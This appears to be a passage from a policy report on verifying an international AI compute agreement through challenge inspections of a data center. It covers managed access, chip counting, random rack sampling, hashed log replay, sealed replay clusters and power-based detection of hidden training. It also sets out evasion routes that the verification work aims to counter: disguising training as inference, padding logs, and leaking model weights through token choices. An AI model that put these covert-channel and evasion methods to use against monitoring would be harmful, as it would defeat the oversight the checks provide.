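Walker advised hosts to be open wherever they had no specific security worry, because this made the inspectors more willing to believe them elsewhere. But when a site seemed too helpful, the inspectors became suspicious and felt they were being led around. A host that did not know the answer to a question should find out rather than guess. Daily contact helped, and Walker recommended two meetings a day to deal with problems.

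He urged the inspectors to look for anomalies and ask the host to explain them. He also warned them not to let their equipment become the focus of the mission, since a team that has brought a heavy instrument a long way can feel obliged to use it.

Other countries followed with their own trial inspections. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists a June 1992 Spanish report on a trial challenge inspection and an October 1991 Swiss report on Switzerland's second trial inspection. Britain also held joint inspections with Germany, according to CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*. By 2002 at least eight countries had run trials, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and the United States, and OPCW representatives had taken part in some of the trials. One later exercise simulated the whole process, from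 the request and a special session of the Executive Council to the final report, as Robert Mathews notes in Thakur and Haru's book.

In all these trials, the host had agreed to the visit and both sides wanted to learn from it. In the British programme, the government was testing its own sites. The trials are good evidence that an innocent state can protect its secrets and still answer most questions, but much weaker evidence about a guilty state. A guilty state would use the same covers and arguments to hide a real weapon, and would not help the inspectors afterwards to understand what they had missed.

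### Managed access in nuclear inspections

The IAEA has more experience with real inspections of this kind. Its Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that most states have since adopted, lets its inspectors visit places beyond those they routinely inspect. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. The state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety and security requirements, or to keep inspectors from learning things that would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

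States have used the access provisions of the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Visits under the Protocol are far easier to start than a challenge inspection because they do not require one government to accuse another. The Protocol also sets a stricter test for managed access, which must not prevent the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has limited access only has to make every reasonable effort to remove the doubt about its compliance.

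Brazil, which has not adopted the Protocol, used shrouding under ordinary nuclear safeguards. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende uranium enrichment plant to protect their design. After months of dispute, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that kept the machines partly hidden while its inspectors checked the equipment around them and the uranium going in and out. Hiding the machines was less of a problem because inspectors could account for the uranium passing through them by weighing and sampling it.

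Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect because the object itself is secret. Britain and Norway have studied how inspectors could confirm that a state has dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one. They held a practice visit in Norway in June 2009 and then a second exercise on how the host's security measures affect an inspection (UKNI, 2012). These exercises, too, were between friendly governments.

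## Inspecting a data hall without reading its screens

Nearly everything of interest in the example cluster's hall is electronic, so State B could cover all 256 racks and still fully comply with paragraph 48. The inspectors would then see only covered racks in a warm room.

### The seven measures in a data hall

Most of the measures carry over easily to data centers. The exception is the test for listed chemicals, whose nearest equivalent is a hardware test limited to one agreed question.

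| Measure in paragraph 48 | What State B would hide | What inspectors would still learn | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers | Network plans, job schedules, contracts, delivery notes | Everything the hardware shows | Arrival dates of the chips, names of users |
| Cover displays, stores and equipment | Wall screens, storage racks, spare parts | Size and power supply of the covered racks | Job status, number of disks and spare chips |
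| Cover computers and electronic systems | All 256 racks and the network switches | Number of racks, heat, main power feeds | Type and number of chips, serial numbers, cabling |
| Log off computers, switch off data displays | Management machines, dashboards, power meters | Everything the hardware shows | Logs, current jobs, how busy the chips have been |
| Limit sample analysis | Everything except one answer, such as whether a chip is the declared model | That answer | Any violation the test does not cover |
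| Random selective access | Every rack the inspectors do not choose | The contents of the chosen racks | Certainty about the rest |
| Admit single inspectors | One area, such as the storage room, from the rest of the team | What one inspector saw | A second opinion |

Logging off hinders the investigation most, because inspectors cannot reconstruct the logs by looking at hardware. The jobs may keep running, so the team could tell from the heat and noise that the hall was busy, but not which jobs it was running or had run in June.

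The same measure protects the weights well, mainly because nobody can type a command that copies them. Reading weights off a screen is a smaller danger, since a screen displaying 1,000 weights per second would take almost 32 years to show a trillion. A knowledgeable visitor who sees a screen for a minute is more likely to pick up a line of code, a training setting or the name of a secret project.

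With the screens off, covering the racks adds little protection for State B's weights, because nobody can read weights by looking at a memory chip. Covers would hide the chips' models, serial numbers and cables, which are the main facts inspectors could still collect. Inspectors should therefore press for the screens to be off and the racks uncovered. An owner that designs its own chips would have a better reason to use covers, but only over those chips.

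Even this arrangement gives the inspectors no evidence of what the chips computed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data center computations if they adopted them today, because one state has no reliable way to know in detail what another state's chips are computing. It concludes that they could after five years of serious effort. State B would still have to give the inspectors another way to resolve the suspicion, such as sealed logs.

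### What the hardware shows

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of hardware as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections.

Inspectors would probably start by counting. Wasil and colleagues see a precedent in New START, a nuclear treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors counted items such as the warheads on a missile. Counting the racks in the example cluster takes minutes, but counting the chips means opening 2,048 servers. If State B's technicians need ten minutes to pull out each server, show it to a pair of inspectors and put it back, four pairs working around the clock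 would need 85 hours, just over the Convention's limit of 84. Each removal would also interrupt any job that used the server.

Identifying the chips is harder than counting them. Each one sits under a metal cooling plate, so an inspector who looks into an open server sees a label and a circuit board but not the chip. A simple command would display the chip's model, but State B has logged everything off. A technician could remove a few cooling plates, or the two sides could agree to take some chips apart in a laboratory, which would cost $200,000 for five chips at $40,000 each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes such destructive tests. It quotes the scale's designers as saying that this level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

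Serial numbers make the count more useful. Inspectors can compare them with a register of each chip's owner and location, and ask the manufacturer when it made and shipped the chip. But a cheat can print a false label. Scher and Thiergart note that some chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a secret digital key that could prove their identity. They doubt that existing chips protect this key well enough to stop a capable state from extracting it and using it to pass off a different chip as the registered one.

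The register would have gaps at first. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. If a chip's serial number were missing from the register, inspectors would have a strong reason to ask questions, but the cause might be poor record-keeping rather than smuggling.

The cabling shows what the chips could do together. If fast links join all 256 racks, the hall can train one large model. If the agreement allows fast links only within groups of two racks, a single thick bundle of cables between groups is a visible violation. An unrestricted hall is harder to interpret, since an owner may install a fast network throughout to be able to switch the hall between training and answering users. Inspectors should also follow the cables that leave the building, because one of them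 might connect the hall to another cluster that shares its work.

Power and cooling equipment sets an upper limit on the site's capacity. Suppose the substation can supply 40 megawatts and the visible racks need 25. The remaining 15 could power 10,000 more chips, so inspectors would want to know what it is for. But data centers often have spare capacity, and State B might be planning another hall. The Convention's rules for challenge inspections also let inspectors ask to see a site from the air, although the state may refuse. A thermal camera above the roof could show which cooling units were working.

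This matters most in the search for hidden rooms. Under Chemical Weapons Convention rules, the host must give inspectors a scale map or sketch showing every structure on the site. Inspectors can compare it with their own measurements and follow power cables and coolant pipes that run into a wall. Baker and colleagues would adopt the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design during construction, when a hidden room is harder to conceal. A secret room with 13 racks would draw about 1.25 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers above roughly 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones, so inspectors on the ground could find a room that satellites would miss.

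Inspectors would learn the least from the storage racks. They could infer little about what the chips computed from the racks' size, since even a large model fits on a pocket-sized drive. State B could cover the racks without hindering the inspection much, provided that nobody could remove or replace the disks. Inspectors could close the cabinets with numbered seals, like those the IAEA uses on nuclear material, and leave the contents unread while the two sides argued about the logs. A seal would not stop someone from erasing the disks over the network, so State B would also have to disconnect them.

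### Which physical facts are secrets

Some of these facts are themselves sensitive. The number and type of chips reveal how much a company has spent and roughly how large a model it can train. Inspectors learn little new from this if the site is already on a register, but at an undeclared military site the same count could reveal the size of an intelligence programme.

The network layout is a more serious commercial secret. Connecting 16,384 chips so that they rarely wait for each other is difficult, and a specialist could learn a lot from the number of switches and the cable routes. To check a rule on wiring, inspectors would need to see the connections between groups, but State B could cover the wiring inside each group.

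Live electrical readings could be the most revealing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip to check whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared. The recordings cover training, answering users and work unrelated to AI, and some include bursts of training hidden inside work declared as answering users. Readings that can help expose a hidden training job also give the sensor's owner some information about legitimate ones.

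A meter for the whole building reveals less, but Baker and colleagues consider such readings too coarse to verify rules on particular kinds of training. They suggest one sensor per chip, or one per rack if the parties can accept larger errors. The example cluster would need 16,384 sensors at one per chip, or 256 at one per rack. Sensors that the inspectors brought with them would record only activity during the visit, months after the alleged run.

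On a military base, the route to the hall may be more sensitive than the hall itself. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Separating them would be cheap for a new data center but very expensive for an existing one.

### When a chip count can clear a site

A complete inventory can sometimes settle a suspicion without any logs. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and does useful work 40 percent of the time, the example cluster's speed is:

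16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.55 × 10^18 operations per second.

A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 1.53 × 10^7 seconds, or 177 days. If State B can prove that all the chips arrived 150 days before the inspection, they could have performed at most 8.5 × 10^25 operations, so this hall cannot have completed the run alone. If the chips arrived 300 days before, there was enough time for the run, but inspectors could not tell from the count whether the chips were used for training, used to answer users, or left idle.

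The installation date matters as much as the number of chips, and State B's delivery notes are weak evidence for it. The manufacturer's records are better, especially if the manufacturer is in another country, because State B cannot have installed a chip before it was made. Inspectors would also have to ask what was in the racks earlier, because an owner could finish a forbidden run on old chips, replace them and present the new ones as proof of innocence.

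This argument becomes much weaker as the forbidden training run gets smaller. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the training of its Claude AI models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, needed fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June.

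In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used more than 10^26. Both can be right, because a limit of 10^26 might still catch the most powerful models of 2026 while missing many that are nearly as good.

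State A accuses State B of carrying out a run of 10^25 operations between 1 June and 29 August, which the cluster could finish in 18 days. Suppose the manufacturer confirms that it delivered every chip on 15 August. The cluster then had only 15 days, enough for 8.5 × 10^24 operations, so it seems State B could not have completed the run.

That conclusion depends on the assumed speed. Chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers, and software sets the precision, so inspectors cannot see it. According to Nesov, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers usually doubles the speed of older chips and multiplies that of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips by 4.4.

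| Assumed speed per chip | Days for 10^26 operations | Days for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 per second, 40 percent use | 177 | 18 |
| 10^15 per second, 60 percent use | 118 | 12 |
| 2 × 10^15 per second, 40 percent use | 88 | 9 |

At either of the higher speeds, 15 days would have been enough. Inspectors trying to clear a site should therefore assume the highest plausible speed, while an accuser trying to show that a run was feasible has to defend a realistic one. Most large clusters will be far older than 18 days anyway, so a chip count could clear few sites under a limit of 10^25.

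### Opening racks at random

Inspectors who cannot open every server can choose racks at random. Scher and Thiergart propose checking a random sample of a site's declared chips. To protect trade secrets, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, where inspectors would look for tampering with the remote monitoring equipment.

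Suppose 13 of the 256 racks, about 5 percent, contain a breach such as unregistered chips or a forbidden cable, and inspectors open 50. The chance that they miss all 13 is:

(206/256) × (205/255) × … × (194/244) ≈ 0.055.

The inspectors therefore have about a 94 percent chance of opening at least one rack with a breach. If only one rack is in breach, the chance is 50 in 256, or about 20 percent. To reach 95 percent in that case, they would have to open 244 of the 256 racks.

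Fifty racks contain 400 servers. If each server took ten minutes, four pairs of inspectors could examine them all in about 17 hours, well within the 84-hour limit. They could select the racks at random, one at a time, and seal each one after checking it, so that staff could not move suspicious parts into racks already checked.

These odds hold only if an inspector recognises the breach once the rack is open. That is reasonable to expect with an extra cable or a missing seal, but much less so with a chip whose internal software has been altered, because it looks like any other chip. If inspectors recognise a breach only half the time, their chance of finding one of the 13 racks falls to about 74 percent.

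How much a missed rack matters depends on the rule. A single unregistered rack is no great threat to a training limit, since it would need more than 12 years to perform 10^25 operations alone. Thirteen racks would need almost a year. Performing that many operations within 90 days would take at least 51 racks at the assumed speed, and inspectors who opened just ten of the 256 would have a 90 percent chance of reaching one of them. But they could not recognize it by looking, because a rack used for a forbidden training run looks exactly like one used to serve customers.

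Random selection also limits the inspectors. If they chose the racks freely, an inspector who wanted to steal a design could pick the rack that contained it. A joint draw would prevent this, but the inspectors could not act on a tip about where to look. As a compromise, the two sides could draw 40 racks at random and let the inspectors choose the other ten.

### The inspectors as a risk

State B has reason to fear that the inspectors might steal its model, as well as what they might find. Two servers can hold a complete copy of a model that is answering users, so any rack the team opens might contain several copies. A small device that got past the login could copy 2 terabytes in 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. The inspectors come from third countries, which may also want the model.

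A chip removed for laboratory tests would carry no model weights, because its memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The disks inside a server might still hold weights, so State B should remove them before anyone takes the server away.

The Convention's rules on equipment suit a chemical plant better than a data hall. Under the Convention's definitions, inspectors use "approved equipment" that the Technical Secretariat has certified, which can include recording materials. The annex's general rules, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), give this equipment and the inspectors' papers and samples some of the protections that diplomats enjoy. If the host believes that an inspector has abused these protections, it consults the Director-General. Consultation may be an adequate response to an improper photograph of a reactor, but it would come too late for a stolen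 AI model, which the thief could copy again within minutes.

An AI agreement would need a stricter rule that nothing capable of storing data leaves the hall until both sides have examined it. Inspectors would leave their phones, watches and laptops at the entrance and write on paper the host supplied. The instruments would stay behind, and each side would take home a signed copy of the readings.

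Deciding who should supply the instruments is harder. If State B supplies the power meter, it can be sure that the meter contains no hidden transmitter, but the inspectors can't be sure that State B hasn't set it to read low. If the inspectors bring the meter, they can trust its readings, but State B has to worry about a transmitter. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices that both sides have vetted. For a short visit, the inspectors could bring ten identical meters, which State B could not have tampered with beforehand. State B would randomly pick five to take apart and one of the others to use in the hall. If the inspectors had tampered with one meter, State B would have a 50 percent chance of finding it and only a 10 percent chance of installing it.

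This method works for a simple meter that an engineer can fully understand. It is less reassuring for a device with its own complex chip, because a careful examination may miss a hidden function, so inspectors have good reason to use tape measures, scales and simple cameras wherever these are adequate. A meter that reports one average per minute also reveals less about a workload than one that takes thousands of readings per second, but it is easier to fool.

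Tampering is a separate danger. An inspector who handled a server could damage it or attach something that sends out data later. The simplest protection is for inspectors to touch nothing. They would choose the server, State B's technician would pull it out, and an escort would film both of them. The film would also protect the inspectors if a rack later failed and its owner blamed them. Each pair would need its own escort, who would need to know what to watch for.

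State B could admit one inspector at a time to the most sensitive areas. This reduces the number of people who see a secret, but a single well-trained engineer may be able to leave with it. A fixed camera could record the visit for the rest of the team, if both sides reviewed the pictures before any left the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that more sensitive facilities might rely more on automated checks, give foreign inspectors less physical access and impose stricter security on their visits. State B would then have fewer foreign inspectors in the hall but more foreign devices, which it would have to examine just as carefully.

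## Checking what the chips computed without seeing the model

A restricted chemical test shows inspectors only whether a sample contains sarin. A similar test for computation would process State B's logs, code and model weights and reveal only one agreed answer, such as whether the logged work matches the declared work. Nobody has built such a test for a large cluster, but researchers have designed one in some detail and tried out several of its parts.

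Inspectors would have to establish whether State B's records are true and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues rightly treat these as separate problems. Inspectors can check that a record is true by rerunning the recorded work, but they need other measurements to find out whether the chips also did unrecorded work.

### From a sealed record to a yes or no

The procedure below follows the working paper in which Cankaya proposes hashing a cluster's network traffic, adapted here to the example cluster's job records.

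1. As each piece of work finishes, State B saves what someone would need to repeat it: the starting weights, the data, the code, the settings and the result. It sends a hash of this record to the inspectorate and keeps the record itself.
2. State B also files a short list that gives the type of work behind each hash, such as training or answering users, and the chip-hours it took.
3. After an accusation, the inspectors draw segments from the list at random.
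4. State B loads the records of those segments into a small, separate cluster that both sides trust. This cluster checks that each record still matches its hash.
5. The cluster repeats the computation and compares the result with the recorded one.
6. Only "match" or "mismatch" leaves the room.

The hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, is commonly 256 bits long, whether the record fills one page or two terabytes. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the record from its hash or to find a second record with the same hash. If each segment covers 10 chip-hours, 90 days of work produce about 3.5 million segments, and all their hashes fit into 113 megabytes.

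A hash doesn't protect a record that someone could guess. If a record said only "training" or "not training", an inspector could hash both and see which hash matched. State B should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

Hashes can also keep the draw fair. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other its hash. After both hashes arrive, the two sides reveal their numbers and combine them to select the segments. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of digital coin flip for a related purpose.

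A match shows only that State B described the work truthfully, so a truthful record of a forbidden training run would also match. The replay cluster therefore has to check the labels: whether a segment is training, how many operations it takes and which weights it starts from. The starting weights matter because State B could log one long run as twenty short ones, each below the ceiling. An agreement could require every training job to start either from random numbers or from the final weights of another logged job. The replay cluster could then link the short runs and add up their operations.

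A smaller system already works in much this way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, which lets a cloud company's customers check its fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The company sends them hashes of the data that passes between blocks of the model. The customers choose which blocks and steps to check, and a secure enclave, a walled-off part of a processor, reruns them. This suits customers who doubt the company, but rival governments would have less reason to trust the enclave, since one of them might know how to break it.

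### What 128 chips can check in 84 hours

Suppose the replay cluster has 128 chips, enough to fill two racks, and runs for the whole of the Convention's 84-hour inspection period. It can then repeat:

128 × 84 = 10,752 chip-hours, or about 0.03 percent of the example cluster's 35.4 million.

In segments of 10 chip-hours, that makes 1,075 samples. If a share *p* of the segments is false, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1,075.

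| False share of the logged segments | Chance that the inspectors draw at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99.998 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 66 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 10 percent |
| None, because State B never logged the forbidden work | 0 |

The training run that State A alleges would have taken a much larger share, about a fifth of the cluster's chip-hours. If State B had logged it as answering users, 14 samples would give the inspectors a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one false segment, and 32 samples would give them a 99.9 percent chance. The 128-chip replay cluster could finish 32 samples in two and a half hours, so a smaller one would be enough to detect false logging on this scale.

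State B could instead log only work it did and exaggerate how long the work took. If every 10-chip-hour segment needed only eight, all 1,075 samples would match, and State B would have 7.1 million spare chip-hours, slightly more than a forbidden run needs. The inspectors should therefore time each replay as well as check its result. Baker and colleagues list unnecessarily slow work as one sign of hidden computing. But State B could fairly reply that large clusters lose time to faults and waiting, and that delays among 16,384 chips are hard to estimate from a test on 128.

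Short segments suit the work of answering users, because a small group of chips can produce each answer independently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that repeating 3,200 typical exchanges with a large model takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. The example chips would need less than three chip-hours for this.

Training is harder to divide into small samples. When the whole cluster trains one model, 10 chip-hours pass in 2.2 seconds, and a replay has to start from the model's exact state at the beginning of that period. If State B saves a checkpoint every hour, repeating the work between two checkpoints takes 16,384 chip-hours, more than the inspectors have. If it saves one every minute, each sample takes 273 chip-hours and the inspectors can check 39. That still gives them a 99.98 percent chance of finding a false entry if a fifth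 of the log is false, but only about a one-in-three chance if 1 percent is.

Storing a 14-terabyte checkpoint for each of the 129,600 minutes in 90 days would cost about $180 million at $100 per terabyte. State B could instead hash every checkpoint, hold it for a few minutes and delete it unless a random draw selected it. Keeping 400 checkpoints would cost $560,000. Each draw would have to come after State B had sent the hashes for that minute. Otherwise, State B could behave honestly only in the minutes it knew had been selected.

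### Why an honest replay can fail to match

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

The same computation can give slightly different results without any fault. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers at once, and the order of addition, which can change the last digit, depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. Even a difference in the last digit produces a completely different hash, so an honest owner could fail a test that compares hashes.

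Cankaya found that these differences are predictable when a model answers users. Repeated runs gave identical results to the last bit, even on different physical chips of the same type, as long as the conditions stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. The owner has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the chips divide the model between them, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch, which is the only one of these that changes from moment to moment.

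Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. Inspectors could therefore check State B's answers without using its type of chip. But the method is slow. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead of imitating an AI chip at around 10,000 times. Inspectors might accept that for a few thousand answers, but not for a minute of training on 16,384 chips.

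Cankaya tested only models answering users. Training adds steps in which chips pool their results, and some common software does this in an unpredictable order. Other versions use a predictable order, and Cankaya notes that developers of leading models already prefer them because they make training more stable. State B might still object to changing its software for inspectors.

The alternative is to accept small differences. *OVIG* (2026) presents a method for comparing gradients (the corrections that training makes to the weights) that allows for the normal variation between honest replays. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes statistical checks of this kind as promising but says they do not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. The inspectors and State B would have to agree beforehand on how large a difference counts as a mismatch, because neither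 would accept a limit that the other chose after seeing the results.

### Keeping the replay cluster from leaking

During a replay, the trusted cluster holds the weights, data and code that State B most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues propose dividing responsibility for the cluster's security. The inspecting side would supply the chips and make sure nobody tampered with them. The owner would control the room around them, block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit how much information could leave.

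Cankaya would go further and put at least three small clusters in a sealed room inside the owner's data center. The owner trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies the last. All the clusters receive the same data, and a result leaves the room only if they all produce it. If the inspectors had hidden a program in their cluster to smuggle out a few lines of code, the output would be blocked because the other clusters would not produce the same lines.

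The inspectors' requests would enter the room through an optical fibre with a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other, so no signal could return. A glass splitter would copy the outgoing signal so that both sides saw exactly what left. The owner's equipment would also convert the light into an electrical signal and back, and send it at set times. This would remove messages hidden in the light or in the timing.

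The fast AI chips in the room could be rigged to return the expected answer without computing it, so Cankaya would give them only the inputs. A much simpler device, which the inspectors can examine more thoroughly, would hold the recorded result and compare it with the chips' output.

Some leakage would remain. A rigged machine could disagree on purpose to send a signal, so the two sides would need a limit on such faults. They could also release one result for the whole inspection instead of 1,075 separate ones. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter, because the inspectors' machines would work directly on weights and customer data.

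Three clusters of 128 chips would cost about $15 million at $40,000 per chip. That is 2.3 percent of the price of the example cluster's hardware, within Cankaya's limit of 10 percent but above the preferred 1 percent. One set could serve several sites if the owners agreed to move their data to it, or if the set were moved between sites. Before any machine left State B's building, State B should remove and destroy the machine's disks.

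Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the room unnecessary, because they could let State B prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a model produced a given answer. Cankaya cites a test in which one A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 128 chips could produce about 48,000 proofs in 84 hours. But the standard systems require the owner to publish the model's design, and nobody has yet reproduced the exact rounding of AI chips inside such a proof. Cankaya therefore treats the proofs as a fallback.

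### Watching the cables

Replay can't find work that State B left out of its log. Hashing the traffic on the external cables could help, because State B would have to show in the replay room that its logged work produced whatever traffic the inspectors asked about. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for this purpose.

The gateway also removes ways to hide messages by replacing the arbitrary numbers in each data packet's header with numbers from the joint coin flip and sending packets at fixed times. Glass splitters let each side check the other's part of the device, so the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Harack and colleagues have proposed a similar "digital perimeter" around a cluster.

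A cheat could still hide data in the model's answers. A model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and a program could choose between them to spell out a secret message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a replay that tolerates rounding differences would allow about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token (the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step). A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 million bits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the example cluster would need about 56 days to leak a two-terabyte model. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

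More basically, the gateway doesn't detect secret training. It makes a secretly trained model hard to get out over the network, but State B could leave the model inside and use it there. The gateway also depends on physical security, as simpler traffic meters do. Nobody has yet demonstrated it in hardware, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

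Taps on the links between chips would observe the computation more directly. Training on many racks needs so much communication that just counting bytes could reveal a large run. A device that hashed the traffic would let inspectors compare it with the logged job, but Cankaya warns that these links carry so much data that the device might have to record only random samples. It is also unclear whether glass splitters work reliably at the speed of the newest links, a question that the engineering company Amodo Design is studying.

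### What power use gives away

Every operation uses energy, so metering power should limit how much work an owner can hide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured that limit on A100 chips and found it loose. Multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying real data, and multiplying numbers stored in fewer bits takes less than multiplying longer ones. An owner could declare energy-intensive work, do it in a way that uses less energy, and use the difference for undeclared work.

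Inspectors with only a meter and a check on the declared number format could not rule out hidden operations equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. This is a theoretical worst case, but in one test Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without raising an alarm.

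Replay makes the meter more useful because it tells inspectors how much energy the declared work should take. If they also know the chips' clock speed and can make certain assumptions about the hidden work and the chips' idle power, the limit falls to 5.9 percent. At a peak of 10^15 operations per second per chip, the example cluster could perform almost 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and 5.9 percent of that is 7.5 × 10^24. This is just below the ceiling of 10^25, so inspectors could only narrowly clear State B using the meter. Over six months, the hidden amount could double and exceed the ceiling. Inspectors also don't yet have a reliable way to establish the clock speed.

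The pattern of power use may reveal more than the total. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, which makes the building's power use rise and fall about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a single power meter for a data center. In five-minute recordings, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

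They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small training tests, this disguise raised the computation needed by 93 to 267 percent. At that rate, State B's run would take 34 to 65 days instead of 18. That still fits within the 90 days, but State B would have to explain away 13 to 25 million chip-hours instead of 6.9 million.

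These results need to be tested on a real data center. Other work with a regular cycle can trigger the same alarm. The meter must take at least two readings per second, so an electricity company's billing records would not show the rhythm.

A sensor on each chip shows much more clearly what the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current to one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, answering users and other work with 97 percent accuracy. They also disguised training as answering users in four ways, and an improved version of the software caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth, which diluted a light form of fine-tuning, was caught only 48 to 88 percent of the time until they added another test.

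Inspectors can't anticipate every way to disguise forbidden work, so in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson recorded only the permitted work and treated anything that looked different as suspicious, an approach that Scher and Thiergart had suggested. The method detected all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among periods of answering users, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on all 16,384 chips of the example cluster would raise almost 1,900 false alarms an hour, though a rate estimated from one alarm is very uncertain.

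The weak point is the reference recording. Kimpson found that mixing a minute and a half of training into about half an hour of the recordings that set the alarm level could completely hide one kind of secret training. The sensor then raised no alarms, so it seemed to be working well. Inspectors would have to watch the owner make the recordings. They would need to do this on several days because, with a reference from one short session, the sensor wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days. Kimpson tested only a single chip and a tiny model with 168 million weights.

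Detailed readings could also expose secrets. Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite research in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. The raw readings should therefore go into the replay room, and only the alarms should come out.

### Asking the chips themselves

AI chips already report their power use, temperature and memory use to the owner's software. Rahman and Tajdari used such readings to detect training in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). According to Kimpson, their method was 98 percent accurate across nine types of chip, but accuracy fell to 43 percent against the most effective disguise. Instead of disguising the training, a dishonest owner could more easily change the readings before anyone else sees them.

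Baker and colleagues describe a stronger version. A chip could start only with approved software, a feature known as secure boot, and then sign a certificate stating which code and data it had used. An inspectorate could check the signature without seeing the code. This would give the most direct evidence, since the other methods infer a chip's work from the outside. Some chips already have parts of this technology, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it with Anthropic in a pilot to test a model confidentially.

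However, Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. Researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections at several large companies, and Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws usually last for the life of the chip. Replacing every chip in the example cluster would cost $655 million, so owners would probably wait until they were already buying new ones.

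The methods compare as follows in late 2026.

| Method | What it could show | What the inspectorate would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of answers to users | Logged answers are genuine | Match or mismatch, types of job | Exact matching works in small tests |
| Replay of training | Logged training is genuine | Match or mismatch, types of job | Unproven for the largest runs |
| Gateway on external cables | Logged work explains what left | Hashes, rough amount of traffic | Detailed design, no hardware yet |
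| Taps between chips | What the chips exchanged | Hashes or amounts of traffic | Open engineering problems |
| Fast power meter for the hall | Large training runs | The hall's power use over time | Simulations only |
| Current sensor on each chip | Work that differs from the declaration | Alarms only | Tests on single chips |
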